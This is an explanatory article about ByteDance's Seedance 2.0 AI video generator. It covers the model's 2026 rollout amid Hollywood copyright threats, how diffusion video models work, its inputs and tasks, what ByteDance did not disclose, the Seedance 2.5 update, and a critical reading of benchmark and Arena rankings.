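# ByteDance's worldwide release of the Seedance 2.0 video generator

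## ByteDance, AI video generators and the law they touch

Seedance 2.0 is an AI model that generates video clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound, from written instructions and any images, video or audio the user supplies. The Chinese company ByteDance launched it in China in February 2026. Within days, realistic clips of famous actors and film characters spread widely on social media, and Hollywood studios, including Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros and Netflix, then threatened legal action over copyright. Press reports in March suggested that ByteDance had paused the release abroad because of the backlash. Late that month, however, ByteDance's video editing app, CapCut, began offering the model to some paying users in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026). The model became available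 in the United States on April 7, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026).

### Names and versions

ByteDance is based in Beijing and runs the short-video platforms TikTok and, in China, Douyin. Its research team, ByteDance Seed, builds the Seedance models. In its technical report on the model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the team writes that its generative models support services used by on the order of a billion people a day. That reach is a large part of why the release mattered, because a start-up with an equally good generator would still have to find users, while ByteDance already had an editing app on users' phones.

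The product names are confusing, because ByteDance sells most of its services under one name in China and another abroad.

| Service | In China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Video editing app | Jianying | CapCut |
| AI image and video generation | Jimeng | Dreamina |
| Cloud business, selling model access to companies | Volcano Engine (or Volcengine) | BytePlus |
| Marketing video tool | Xiaoyunque | Pippit |

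People in China can also use the model through Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot there. Most consumers outside China use Seedance in CapCut or Dreamina. Companies that want to build it into their own software use BytePlus or resellers such as Higgsfield.ai, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The model is called "Dreamina Seedance 2.0" abroad, while Volcano Engine lists it as doubao-seedance-2-0-260128, where the last six digits appear to be a date, January 28, 2026.

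Seedance 2.0 was the third main version in eight months. ByteDance Seed published its paper on Seedance 1.0 on June 11, 2025 and released Seedance 1.5 Pro, which added sound, on December 16, according to the list of models in *TREND-10K* (2026), a paper on measuring video quality. ByteDance's announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), is dated February 12, 2026, though some Chinese users had access to the model a little earlier.

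Seedance 2.5 succeeded 2.0 on July 31, 2026 and doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) introduced it to international users the same day, whereas 2.0 took about six weeks to become available outside China. Filmmaker Junie Lau has since said that Seedance 3.0 will come out in late December 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), but ByteDance has not announced it.

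### How a diffusion model makes a video

Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 Pro are diffusion models, like most leading video generators. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into an image, video or sound by removing the noise in steps. ByteDance has disclosed little about the architecture of 2.0, so the best example from the same family is the first version, which ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes in detail.

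The process starts with compression, because raw video is enormous. Take a five-second clip of 121 frames, each 864 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That comes to about 150 million numbers. Seedance 1.0 first passes the clip through an encoder, one half of a network called a variational autoencoder, which shrinks it by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width. Each position in the smaller grid then holds 48 numbers in place of 3. The overall ratio is

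$$\frac{48}{3 \times 4 \times 16 \times 16} = \frac{1}{64}$$

so the clip comes down to roughly 2.4 million numbers, spread over about 50,000 positions. Engineers call this compressed version the latent. The other half of the autoencoder, the decoder, turns a latent back into pixels. Compression has a price: detail that the decoder cannot restore will be missing from every video the system makes, however good the rest of it is.

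Training happens on these latents. The training software takes the latent of a real clip, $z_0$, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$. In the textbook version,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. At low $t$ the clip is slightly grainy; at the highest $t$ nothing recognisable remains. The network then receives the noisy latent, the step number and a description of the clip, and has to predict the noise. *Latent Space Jam* (2026) writes this network as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, with $c$ for the description or other guiding signal and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable weights. Training nudges the weights so that the prediction gets closer to the noise that the software really added.

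Guessing noise teaches a network about video because separating the noise from a clip requires an estimate of what the clip looked like. When the noise is light, only fine texture is missing, but when it is heavy, the network has little information except the description. It can then do well only if its weights encode what clips with that description tend to look like, such as how a horse gallops or where the shadows fall at noon.

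To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the system subtracts part of it, and the loop repeats. Each pass leaves something a little more like a compressed video. Subtracting all the predicted noise at once would not work well, because the network's best single guess from pure noise is something like a blurred average of all the clips that could fit the prompt. Small steps let the result settle on one of them, and a different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt. When the steps are done, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes the same sequence. The loop works on the entire clip at once rather than frame by frame. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* notes that this makes the process slow and prevents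 a user from changing course halfway.

A language model converts the prompt into numbers, which the video network processes alongside the latent at every step. Seedance 1.0 was trained on long, detailed descriptions of actions, camera movement, appearance and style. People don't type prompts like that, so a second language model first expands the user's short request into a similar description.

Users can steer a video generator with a starting picture as well as with words, which is called image-to-video. Seedance 1.0 places the clean picture next to the noise and marks which frames are given, and the network fills in the others. This lets one model handle both text-to-video and image-to-video. Seedance 2.0 adds reference-to-video, in which the output should follow images, clips and sounds that the user supplies.

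Seedance 1.0 generates video at 480p, then uses a second diffusion model to enlarge it to 720p or 1080p. ByteDance Seed also used a technique called distillation to train the system to work with far fewer denoising passes. Together with other engineering, this made generation more than ten times faster. A five-second clip at 1080p took 41.4 seconds to generate on a single Nvidia L20 chip.

### Why motion, consistency and sound are hard

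A video generator has more to get right than an image generator. *Temporal Aware Pruning for Efficient Diffusion-based Video Generation* (2026) describes the extra burden as handling appearance, movement and continuity between frames at the same time. Viewers notice when a jacket has five buttons in one frame and four in the next, even if they don't care how many it has.

Early video generators were image generators with added layers that linked neighbouring frames. They tended to flicker and to fail at large movements. *Zero-Shot Video Deraining with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to compressing each frame separately, which introduced small differences between frames, and to linking frames over too short a span. Newer models, including Seedance 1.0, compress a stretch of frames together.

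Longer links across time take a lot of computation, though. Modern video generators use transformers, networks in which every position can draw on information from every other. With 50,000 positions, that means about 2.5 billion pairs in every such layer at every denoising step. Doubling the length of the clip quadruples the number, which largely explains why clips are still measured in seconds. Seedance 1.0 reduces the computation by using two kinds of layer. Some compare positions only within a single frame, which brings the count down to about 81 million pairs. Others compare positions across all the frames, but only inside small windows of the picture.

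Slow motion can also distort comparisons between video generators. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) reports that several leading models produced slow motion, which made the footage look more stable but lifeless. A test that only counts deformed limbs would reward this, so any claim that one generator produces "better" motion than another depends on whether the test scored liveliness as well as stability.

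Sound adds constraints to video generation. The sound of a slamming door has to land on the frame where the door shuts, lips have to match syllables, and in a conversation only the speaker's mouth should move. A system that adds a soundtrack afterward can manage rain or music but will struggle with speech, because the lip movements are already fixed. Seedance 1.5 Pro generates picture and sound together in two parallel branches that exchange information, which helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. ByteDance Seed's list of remaining faults in *Seedance 2.0* includes small deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases, distorted audio, and lip-sync errors when several people speak. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their products' defects, so these admissions are probably more reliable than the praise around them. ByteDance still named complex motion and interactions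 between several subjects as weak points in Seedance 2.5.

### Three legal questions

The dispute between ByteDance and Hollywood mixes up three separate questions, and a company could win on one and lose on another.

**Training.** One legal question is whether a developer infringes copyright by copying films and programmes to train a model. The Seedance 1.0 team gathered raw videos, cut them into clips of at most 12 seconds, cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles where it could, wrote descriptions, and encoded the results as latents. This work requires copies of the videos, even though the finished network contains numerical weights rather than a library of clips. The team described its material as "ethically and legally sourced content from diverse public and licensed repositories". However, a film trailer's being publicly available online does not mean that the studio agreed to its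 use in training. ByteDance has not disclosed the training data for 2.0.

In the United States, the usual defence to a copyright claim is fair use, which allows some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission. Courts apply it case by case, weighing the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

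Other countries have their own exceptions, some broader and some narrower, and copyright law generally applies to acts within a country's borders. Where the copying took place can therefore matter a good deal. A Chinese company that trained its model on servers in China could argue that American law does not cover the training, whether or not a court would consider it fair use. That argument gets weaker once the company offers the model to Americans, because copyright holders can then sue over outputs in the United States.

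Whether a generated clip infringes copyright depends mainly on how it compares with the protected work, not on how the model was trained. Copyright covers specific expression, which can include a distinctive character, but not a genre or general style. Anyone is free to make a moody space adventure, but not to use a recognisable Darth Vader in it. It can also be unclear who is responsible for an infringing clip, since the user typed the prompt and the company built and sold the tool.

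If a model produces a cartoon character from a text prompt alone, that strongly suggests its training data included pictures of the character. If the user first uploaded a picture of the character as a reference, the resemblance may have come from the upload. The clip is then much weaker evidence about training, though it could still infringe.

**Likeness.** In the United States, the main protection against unauthorised use of a real person's face, body or voice is the right of publicity. This right is separate from copyright, comes mostly from state law and belongs to the person, so an actor can have a claim where no studio does. For example, a generated fight between two film stars on an invented rooftop might copy no existing scene but still use both men's faces. A clip of an animated character, on the other hand, can infringe a studio's copyright without using any real person's likeness.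 Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so it does not settle a likeness claim, where defendants more often invoke freedom of expression.

ByteDance can respond to the complaints by blocking prompts that name a character or refusing uploads that show real faces. If these filters work, the generator will produce fewer infringing clips, but they can't undo any copying that took place during training. To address that copying, a developer needs a licence, a legal exception, or a new model trained on different data.

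## What Seedance 2.0 takes in, produces and discloses about its design

A user gives Seedance 2.0 a written prompt and, optionally, up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The model returns a video of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. ByteDance Seed published these limits in April 2026 in its report on the model, *Seedance 2.0*, and gave the native resolution as 480p or 720p, meaning the shorter side of the picture is 480 or 720 pixels before any enlargement. ByteDance also offers Seedance 2.0 Fast, a variant that generates clips faster.

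The limits for the three file types add up to 15 files, but Adobe's help page *Generate videos with Seedance* sets an overall maximum of 12 for people who use the model in Adobe's software. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists six aspect ratios for clips, from very wide (21:9) to the upright format of phone videos (9:16). One clip can contain several shots, which the model generates in a single pass along with the cuts between them. This helps a character look the same from shot to shot.

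### Later versions and higher resolutions

ByteDance released a "mini" version of Seedance 2.0 in June, on June 22 according to Vercel's *Seedance 2.0 Mini*. The mini version accepts as many images and video clips as the standard model and makes clips of the same length. APIYI, which resells access to the Chinese service, describes it as faster and about half the price, with a maximum resolution of 720p.

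Several companies also advertise 1080p output, which the April report does not mention. Magnific's *Seedance 2.0 Pro integration* offers it, APIYI offers it on the standard model only, and Cloudflare's documentation page, also titled *Seedance 2.0*, includes a 1080p example. Three sellers are unlikely to have invented the same setting, so ByteDance probably added it later. In June, ByteDance announced native 4K with 10-bit colour, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p one, and 10-bit colour has 1,024 levels per colour channel instead of the usual 256, which gives editors more room to adjust the colours afterward.

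It is less clear how Seedance 2.0 produces higher-resolution video. At 1080p, it may enlarge a smaller video with a second model, as Seedance 1.0 did. This would matter to anyone who needs legible small print, because the second model would have to estimate detail missing from the smaller video.

### The tasks

The simplest tasks are text-to-video and image-to-video. Magnific's version accepts both an opening and a closing frame, and the model generates the video between them.

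Reference-to-video is looser. A photo of a dog used as an opening frame fixes the dog's pose, the background and the framing. The same photo used as a reference fixes only what the dog looks like, so the video can show it from behind, running along a beach. ByteDance distinguishes four kinds of reference:

- **Subject:** who or what appears. The user can supply pictures, a video, or a picture together with a recording of a voice.
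- **Motion:** how something moves. For example, the model can take the steps from a dance video and give them to a different dancer.
- **Effects and creative ideas:** a visual trick from another clip, such as a person dissolving into petals.
- **Style:** the overall look, such as oil painting or felt animation, taken from a picture or a clip.

Editing changes part of an existing video, such as a character, an action or the setting, and should leave the rest as it was. Continuation and extension both add footage. ByteDance describes continuation in terms of plot, so the new footage can move on to the next event in the story. Extension should lengthen the video without a visible join, either before its first frame or after its last. Users can also combine tasks, for instance by replacing a person in a video with someone from a photo.

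In the prompt, users refer to files by labels such as @Image1 and @Video1 and describe the role of each in ordinary language, as the cloud company Novita explains in its guide, *Seedance 2.0*. One of ByteDance's own sample prompts gives each of four pictures a different role. The first contains a storyboard with camera directions, and the others show the character, the setting and the props.

ByteDance Seed divides these tasks into 22 combinations of inputs and says Seedance 2.0 supports 20. By the same count, Vidu Q2 Pro, from the Chinese company ShengShu, supports 13, while Kling O1 and Kling 3 Omni, both from ByteDance's rival Kuaishou, support 10 and 9. ByteDance chose the categories, so the totals somewhat favor its own model. It also describes continuation and extension as exclusive to Seedance, but this is true only in comparison with those three rivals. Elsewhere in the report, its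 testers compare Seedance's extensions with those of Google's Veo 3.1, which can also extend videos, though only ones it generated. Extension was Seedance's weakest reference task in those tests.

ByteDance's report contradicts itself on audio editing. It includes audio among the things models must edit in its benchmark, but lists audio editing as one of two tasks that no tested model supports. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says users can edit audio. The list of unsupported tasks is probably the most reliable of these because it is explicit, at least for the version ByteDance tested in April.

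### A product advertisement, step by step

Advertising is one of the main commercial uses. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine named batch production of advertising material among the existing uses when it opened the model to companies on April 14. ByteDance's launch post includes an advertisement for a fictional cola, made from one picture and a prompt, in which a figure in a painting reaches out of the frame to steal a drink.

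Suppose a small company wants to advertise a green enamel kettle. It has a photo of the kettle on a white background, a phone video in which the camera circles a coffee cup and then rises, and a short guitar track. An employee uploads all three, chooses 15 seconds, 720p and the upright format, and writes:

> The kettle in @Image1 stands on a wooden table by a window at dawn. Copy only the camera movement from @Video1. Use @Audio1 as the music and start the steam on its first strong beat. End on a close-up with the words "Good morning".

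The photo controls the kettle's colour, proportions and handle shape. It shows only one side, so when the camera circles round, the model has to generate the other side without a reference. The company could fix this by uploading photos from more angles, since it has used only one of the nine image slots.

The phone video controls the camera's path and speed. It also shows a cup, a kitchen and its lighting, none of which the company wants, so the text includes the word "only" to exclude them. The guitar track influences the mood and timing, so the steam should rise on the beat. The wooden table, dawn light, steam and slogan come from the text alone, and the model fills in anything unspecified, such as the view from the window.

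A few things are likely to go wrong. ByteDance admits that the model still makes mistakes with lettering, so the employee should check the slogan and any brand name on the kettle. The music may also change. ByteDance says the model follows the "acoustic characteristics" of supplied audio, which is not a promise to reproduce a recording. If the company has paid for that track, it would be safer to add the original in an editing app afterward.

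If the employee tells the model to use the photo as the opening frame, rather than as a subject reference, and also to copy the camera movement, the two instructions compete. In ByteDance's tests of that combination, Seedance followed the supplied movement better than its rivals but preserved the opening frame far less faithfully than Kling 3 Omni. A seller who needs the product to look exactly right in the first frame might reasonably prefer Kling.

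If the company also sells a red kettle, the employee can upload the finished clip with a photo of the red kettle and ask the model to swap it in. This is much less work than starting again, but the table or the window may change slightly. ByteDance reports that every model it tested sometimes altered parts of a video that the user wanted to keep.

### What ByteDance left out

The April report consists of a short introduction, a long evaluation and a list of contributors. More than two dozen tables cover test results and supported tasks. None gives the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), the amount or sources of training data, or the computing power used in training. The report doesn't include a diagram of the network or describe its layers.

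ByteDance calls the architecture "unified", "highly efficient" and "large-scale", and the launch post adds the slightly more informative "sparse". If 2.0 compresses video the way 1.0 did, a 15-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second occupies about 330,000 positions. Comparing every position with every other would then mean about 107 billion pairs in each layer, over 40 times as many as for a five-second clip at 480p. ByteDance hasn't explained whether "sparse" means that the network skips most of these comparisons or that it activates only some of its weights for each input.

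The Seedance 2.0 report has one short paragraph on safety. ByteDance Seed writes that it has a "structured safety assessment framework" but does not describe the tests or give any results. The report also mentions a study in which people tried to distinguish Seedance's videos from real footage, but it omits the result, which would have been useful to anyone worried about deceptive videos.

Companies often withhold such details to protect their lead over competitors, and studios' threats to sue gave ByteDance another reason not to disclose its training data. Whatever the motive, outsiders can judge the model by its output but can't check what data it was trained on or independently estimate what it costs to run.

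### What the earlier reports disclosed

ByteDance Seed used to publish much more about the design of its models. *Seedance 1.0*, from June 2025, has sections on the network, the data, the training stages and methods for speeding up generation. *Seedance 1.5 pro*, from December 2025, covers design in the abstract and introduction, and the rest is evaluation. Both papers describe earlier models, so what follows applies to 2.0 only by inference.

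**Describing the training clips.** A video generator learns what words mean from the descriptions attached to its training clips. If no description mentions the camera moving left, the model can't learn to follow the instruction "move left". For Seedance 1.0, annotators wrote detailed descriptions of some clips, and the team trained a separate model on these to describe the rest in Chinese and English. Clips with several shots had a description for each shot, in order, which taught the video generator to match a sequence of instructions to a sequence of shots.

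For image-to-video, the team also paired some training examples with short descriptions of the movement alone, since the opening picture already shows details such as the room and the clothes. This trained the network to take the appearance from the picture and the action from the text.

For 1.5 Pro, the descriptions also covered sound, and ByteDance Seed selected clips whose sound matched the picture. This matters because much online video has music or commentary laid over it, and a model trained on such clips would learn that a slamming door often makes no noise.

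**Training in stages.** Seedance 1.0 started with small still images, moved on to clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames per second, and then to larger pictures and 24 frames per second. Starting small is cheaper, and the network can learn what a horse looks like before it has to learn how one gallops. The training method was flow matching, a close relative of the noise-prediction recipe. In its usual form, the software mixes a compressed clip $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in a straight line,

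$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - z_0$ that leads from the clip to the noise. To generate a video, the system starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backward.

ByteDance Seed trained the linked video and audio branches of Seedance 1.5 Pro on tasks with and without sound, so that the model could also learn from silent clips. The Seedance 1.5 Pro report doesn't give the size of either branch or how often they exchange information.

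**Tuning with rewards.** A network trained only to imitate clips will imitate mediocre ones too. To correct this, ByteDance Seed used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people prefer. People compared videos on one quality at a time, such as motion, and picked the best and the worst, subject to the condition that the "best" video was not inferior in other respects. From these choices the team trained three reward models, which are networks that score videos automatically. The first scored the match with the prompt and the soundness of the structure, the second scored motion, and the third scored beauty in selected frames. The training then adjusted the generator to increase a combined score, which in its simplest form is

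$$R = w_1 R_{\text{foundation}} + w_2 R_{\text{motion}} + w_3 R_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

where the weights $w$ set the importance of each part. ByteDance has not published the weights, though they shape the result a good deal: too little weight on motion would favour slow, lifeless clips. For 1.5 Pro, the team added a reward for the quality of the sound.

The tenfold speedup of Seedance 1.0 came from several sources. The largest that the report quantifies is a distillation technique that alone made the main network four times faster. A smaller decoder doubled the speed of converting the result back into pixels, and rewritten low-level code added 15%. Seedance 1.5 Pro also became more than ten times faster through distillation, less precise arithmetic and splitting the work across chips.

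### How much of this applies to 2.0

Detailed descriptions, reward tuning and distillation very probably carried over to Seedance 2.0, because they worked and a team that released three versions in eight months had little time to replace them all. There is also some direct evidence for the tuning. ByteDance Seed writes that it used the results of its real-or-generated study in tuning the model's visual style, and its April report cites two of the team's own papers on reward methods among the "key components" of its technology.

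It is harder to tell whether 2.0 keeps the two-branch design of 1.5 Pro. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes 2.0 as a move from parallel streams of sound and picture to joint generation in a unified system, and ByteDance's launch post draws a similar contrast. This wording suggests a single network for everything, but it is weak evidence because ByteDance Seed had already used "unified" and "joint" for 1.5 Pro, which has two branches. The training data for 2.0 is even more uncertain. Handling reference clips and edits probably required new kinds of examples, such as pairs of videos that differ in one respect, but neither earlier report describes any.

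### What Seedance 2.5 changed

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31, 2026, and says it builds on the architecture of 2.0. Most of the visible changes are larger limits. The new model accepts up to 50 reference files at once, and sound can now be the only reference (APIYI, *Seedance 2.5 is live*, 2026).

| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip per generation | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
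| Reference images | 9 | 30 |
| Reference video clips | 3 | 10 |
| Reference audio clips | 3 | 10 |
| Highest resolution | 720p in April, 4K announced in June | 1080p in August |

A standard television commercial lasts thirty seconds, so the kettle company could now generate a complete one in a single pass. Users can tell longer stories by extending a clip repeatedly, and ByteDance says the results can run to several minutes with the same characters and settings. Small errors could still build up, since each extension starts from generated footage.

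Users can now edit a chosen moment in the picture or sound, for instance to change what a character does between the fourth and seventh seconds. ByteDance also says that it improved green-screen work and changes of camera angle, both of which film and advertising editors need regularly. One of its sample prompts, for a Peking opera scene, is divided into timed segments with separate directions for each, like a shot list.

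ByteDance promised native 4K when it previewed Seedance 2.5 in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*. At the end of August, however, APIYI offered 1080p at most, and Cloudflare's documentation that month listed only 480p and 720p. At that point, customers who wanted ByteDance's highest advertised resolution had to use Seedance 2.0 and accept clips half as long.

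## How good the videos are

ByteDance Seed's April report, *Seedance 2.0*, says the model's close-ups nearly match live-action footage. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, written soon after the February launch, went further, calling the early samples "clearly a leap ahead of any other video model" and suggesting that the tool could produce million-dollar scenes for tens of dollars.

That judgement rested on viral clips, and people who post AI videos pick their best ones. By November, DoNews complained in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* that every video model looks "Hollywood-level" at its launch event. A fairer test would choose the prompts in advance and count the failures.

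### ByteDance's own test

ByteDance Seed developed its test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry. Software measures the more objective qualities, such as stable motion. Experts, including people from advertising and game production, rate the more subjective ones, such as beauty, without knowing which model made each clip. Most scores run from 1 to 5, and ByteDance counts 3 as usable, 4 as satisfying and 5 as delightful.

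In text-to-video, Seedance 2.0 came first on all six measures. Its rivals from other companies were Kling 2.6, Kling 3.0, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1.

| Text-to-video measure | Seedance 2.0 | Best outside rival | Seedance clips rated 4 or 5 | Seedance clips rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 (Kling 3.0) | 67% | 10% |
| Following the prompt, picture | 3.43 | 2.81 (Sora 2 Pro) | 51% | 8% |
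| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 (Kling 3.0) | 62% | 9% |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.76 (Sora 2 Pro) | 62% | 7% |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 (Kling 3.0) | 68% | 14% |
| Following the prompt, sound | 3.56 | 2.92 (Sora 2 Pro) | 58% | 27% |

These are big leads. Only 28% of Kling 3.0's clips scored 4 or above for motion, and no outside rival reached 10% for audio quality. The choice of languages doesn't explain Seedance's lead in audio. Four of the 17 audio categories involve Chinese speech or opera, but Seedance also scored 4.17 for audio quality in English, a full point above Kling 3.0.

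Only 8% of clips got a 5 for following the prompt, so at most 8% can have got a 5 on all three picture measures. Likewise, at most 51% got 4 or above on all three. On average, a user would need to generate at least two clips to get one with 4 or above on all three, and at least twelve to get one with straight 5s. The actual numbers could be higher, because the clips with the best motion weren't necessarily the ones that followed the prompt.

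I would put more weight on what the tables omit.

ByteDance presents narrative quality as one of the main additions to the new benchmark, but none of the result tables has a score for it. Narrative quality covers whether the camera work supports the story, whether a vague prompt leads to a coherent plot, and whether the lighting, costumes and sets belong together. The reviewers' list of faults includes a camera that crosses the imaginary line between two characters, which makes them seem to swap sides.

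ByteDance also chose the prompts and scoring rules, and it tunes its models on human ratings of similar qualities. A model trained toward its developer's idea of good motion will probably do well when the developer tests for the same thing, even if the test is honest.

### How many clips the scores rest on

ByteDance doesn't say how many clips it tested, but the percentages allow a good guess. The smallest share above zero on the picture measures is 0.31%, which matches one clip in 326. Seedance's motion results fit the same total, with 318 clips rated 3 or above, 219 rated 4 or above, and 34 rated 5. The audio percentages fit a total of 224 clips. The picture scores for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 fit slightly smaller totals, 315 and 289, perhaps because those models refused some prompts or failed to return a video.

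ByteDance divides the picture results into 30 categories, which average about 11 clips each. The category averages suggest groups of 7 to 14 clips. For instance, Seedance's highest motion score, 4.43 for scenes that match features to several characters, equals 31 points over seven clips. If one of those clips had received a 3 instead of a 5, the average would have been 4.14. The group sizes and point totals are inferred from rounded figures, though the best-fitting sizes add up to exactly 326 clips.

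Seedance's overall lead in motion is far too large to be luck. With 326 clips, chance would typically move its 67% by no more than about 5 percentage points either way, and Kling 3.0 was 39 points behind. The category scores are much less reliable. Sora 2 Pro beat Seedance at following abstract prompts, 4.17 to 3.86, but that comparison probably used only six clips from one model and seven from the other.

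At least one number in the report also looks wrong. In the image-to-video test, Kling 2.6 scored 0.56 for following instructions about animal sounds, on a scale that starts at 1. Reviewers may have entered zeros for silent clips, but ByteDance doesn't explain the score.

### Where Seedance 2.0 fell behind

Seedance 2.0 also came first on all six overall measures in image-to-video, but some of the margins were smaller. It scored 3.31 for preserving the supplied picture, against 3.18 for Kling 3.0. Its average motion score was 2.87 in scenes of everyday physical reactions and 2.71 in scenes with advanced camera movement, where it tied with Kling 3.0. Both averages are below the level ByteDance considers usable.

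The clearest defeats came in tasks that start from existing footage or combine several inputs. Some of these tasks are scored from 1 to 3, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other tasks.

| Task | Scale | Seedance 2.0 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a video as instructed | 1–3 | 1.93 | 2.78 (Veo 3.1) |
| Keeping the opening frame while copying a movement | 1–5 | 2.71 | 4.31 (Kling 3 Omni) |
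| Editing a video as instructed | 1–3 | 2.20 | 2.29 (Kling O1) |

When extending videos, Veo earned the top mark on 89% of its clips and Seedance on 32%. Veo had the easier task of extending its own videos, and its score could come from as few as nine clips. Even so, Seedance fell short of full marks about two times in three, which matters to a user who wants to lengthen a clip.

Seedance's loss in editing matters less because the gap is tiny and Seedance was much better at leaving the rest of the video unchanged. It scored 3.75 out of 5 on that measure, against 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni.

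ByteDance also lists faults that may not show up in average scores, such as fine visual noise and trouble keeping several characters consistent. When the model continues an existing video, the colours may shift, and a character may disappear or appear twice. An editor can work around some of these faults by cutting away early, but if a character disappears in the middle of a conversation, the editor usually has to generate the clip again.

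### Blind votes on Arena

Arena is a public website, created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, where visitors see the outputs of two unnamed models side by side and choose the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess Elo ratings. ByteDance doesn't employ the voters, so their votes are a useful check on the company's own test.

On April 8, 2026, Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video lists. In text-to-video, it scored 1450 based on 2,702 votes, 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1. In image-to-video, it scored 1449 based on 6,998 votes, 29 points ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine. Arena still marked both Seedance scores as preliminary.

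Only the difference between two Elo scores has a meaning. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, the usual formula for its expected share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Seedance's 79-point lead over Veo in text-to-video means that voters would prefer it about 61% of the time, and its 29-point lead over Grok in image-to-video means they would prefer it about 54% of the time. Allowing for the margins of error, the 61% figure could be roughly 58% to 64%, so Seedance was clearly ahead of Veo.

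ByteDance points out that Seedance won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, and concludes that voters care more about motion and coherence than about resolution. Veo's scores support this, since its 1080p entry had 1371 points and its standard entry 1369. But this also limits how useful Arena is to a film studio, because viewers comparing short clips in a browser may not notice missing detail that would be obvious on a cinema screen.

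Arena gave Seedance a "rank spread" of 1 to 1, meaning that first place was the only overall rank the model could plausibly hold given the statistical error. ByteDance also reads too much into this figure, taking it as a sign that the model was consistently best across different qualities, which the spread doesn't measure.

### New rivals

Seedance's lead soon shrank when Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 entered the rankings in early April. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that HappyHorse trailed Seedance on Arena by only 16 points in text-to-video and 10 in image-to-video. HappyHorse led three of the four video categories on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and its related leaderboards, which, like Arena, rely on blind votes. By June the two models were tied at 1211 in text-to-video with sound, over 100 points ahead of Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1.

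On May 12, ByteDance still ranked first in text-to-video, with 1457 points from 22,185 votes, and Alibaba was second with 1435 (Arena, 2026). By early September, two Google models led the list with 1515 and 1511 points, and two ByteDance models were sixth and seventh with 1482 and 1479. The seventh-place model is probably Seedance 2.0, because it had 13 times as many votes as the sixth-place model and so had probably been on the list much longer.

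Seedance 2.0 had fallen to seventh place, but the top model had only a 36-point lead over it, which means winning about 55% of their comparisons. The scores of several models in between were too close to separate. Seedance 2.0's score had even risen since May, presumably because new models and new votes changed scores across the list, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that its videos got better.

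The rankings kept changing in the autumn. Kling 4.0 became available to everyone on October 15, and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both Arena video lists on November 5, according to DoNews. In the week ending November 15, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh on Arena's video list and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was eighth, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Wan 3.0 had entered in the top three two months earlier, 凤凰网 reported in September.

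Free competitors are also close behind. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that at least one open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, had reached the top three in Artificial Analysis's votes by November.

Seedance 2.5 ranked no higher than the model it replaced. Its main improvements are longer clips and more reference files, which may not help it in votes between two short clips. 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a hands-on review from August, found that the new version makes longer, steadier videos but is still weak on details.

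DoNews reports that working creators have more basic complaints about current video models: a character's face changes between shots, noodles twist unnaturally around chopsticks, and Chinese shop signs turn into gibberish. DoNews's testers spent about 100 yuan on a handful of videos, so they judged models partly by how many attempts it took to get a usable clip. Arena's votes don't measure this, because a voter sees only one clip from each model.

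### Academic tests

Researchers outside ByteDance have tested narrower skills. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests whether video generators can predict what should happen next in a scene. Experts rated each clip for reasoning quality, consistency over time and visual appeal. Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score, followed by Kling, Veo 3.1-Fast and Wan 2.6.

Some of the models in that test did well on scenes about people or general knowledge but worse on logic and on structured information, where the video has to show exact changes. A clip can look convincing but get the outcome wrong, which matters much more in a science explainer than in a perfume advertisement.

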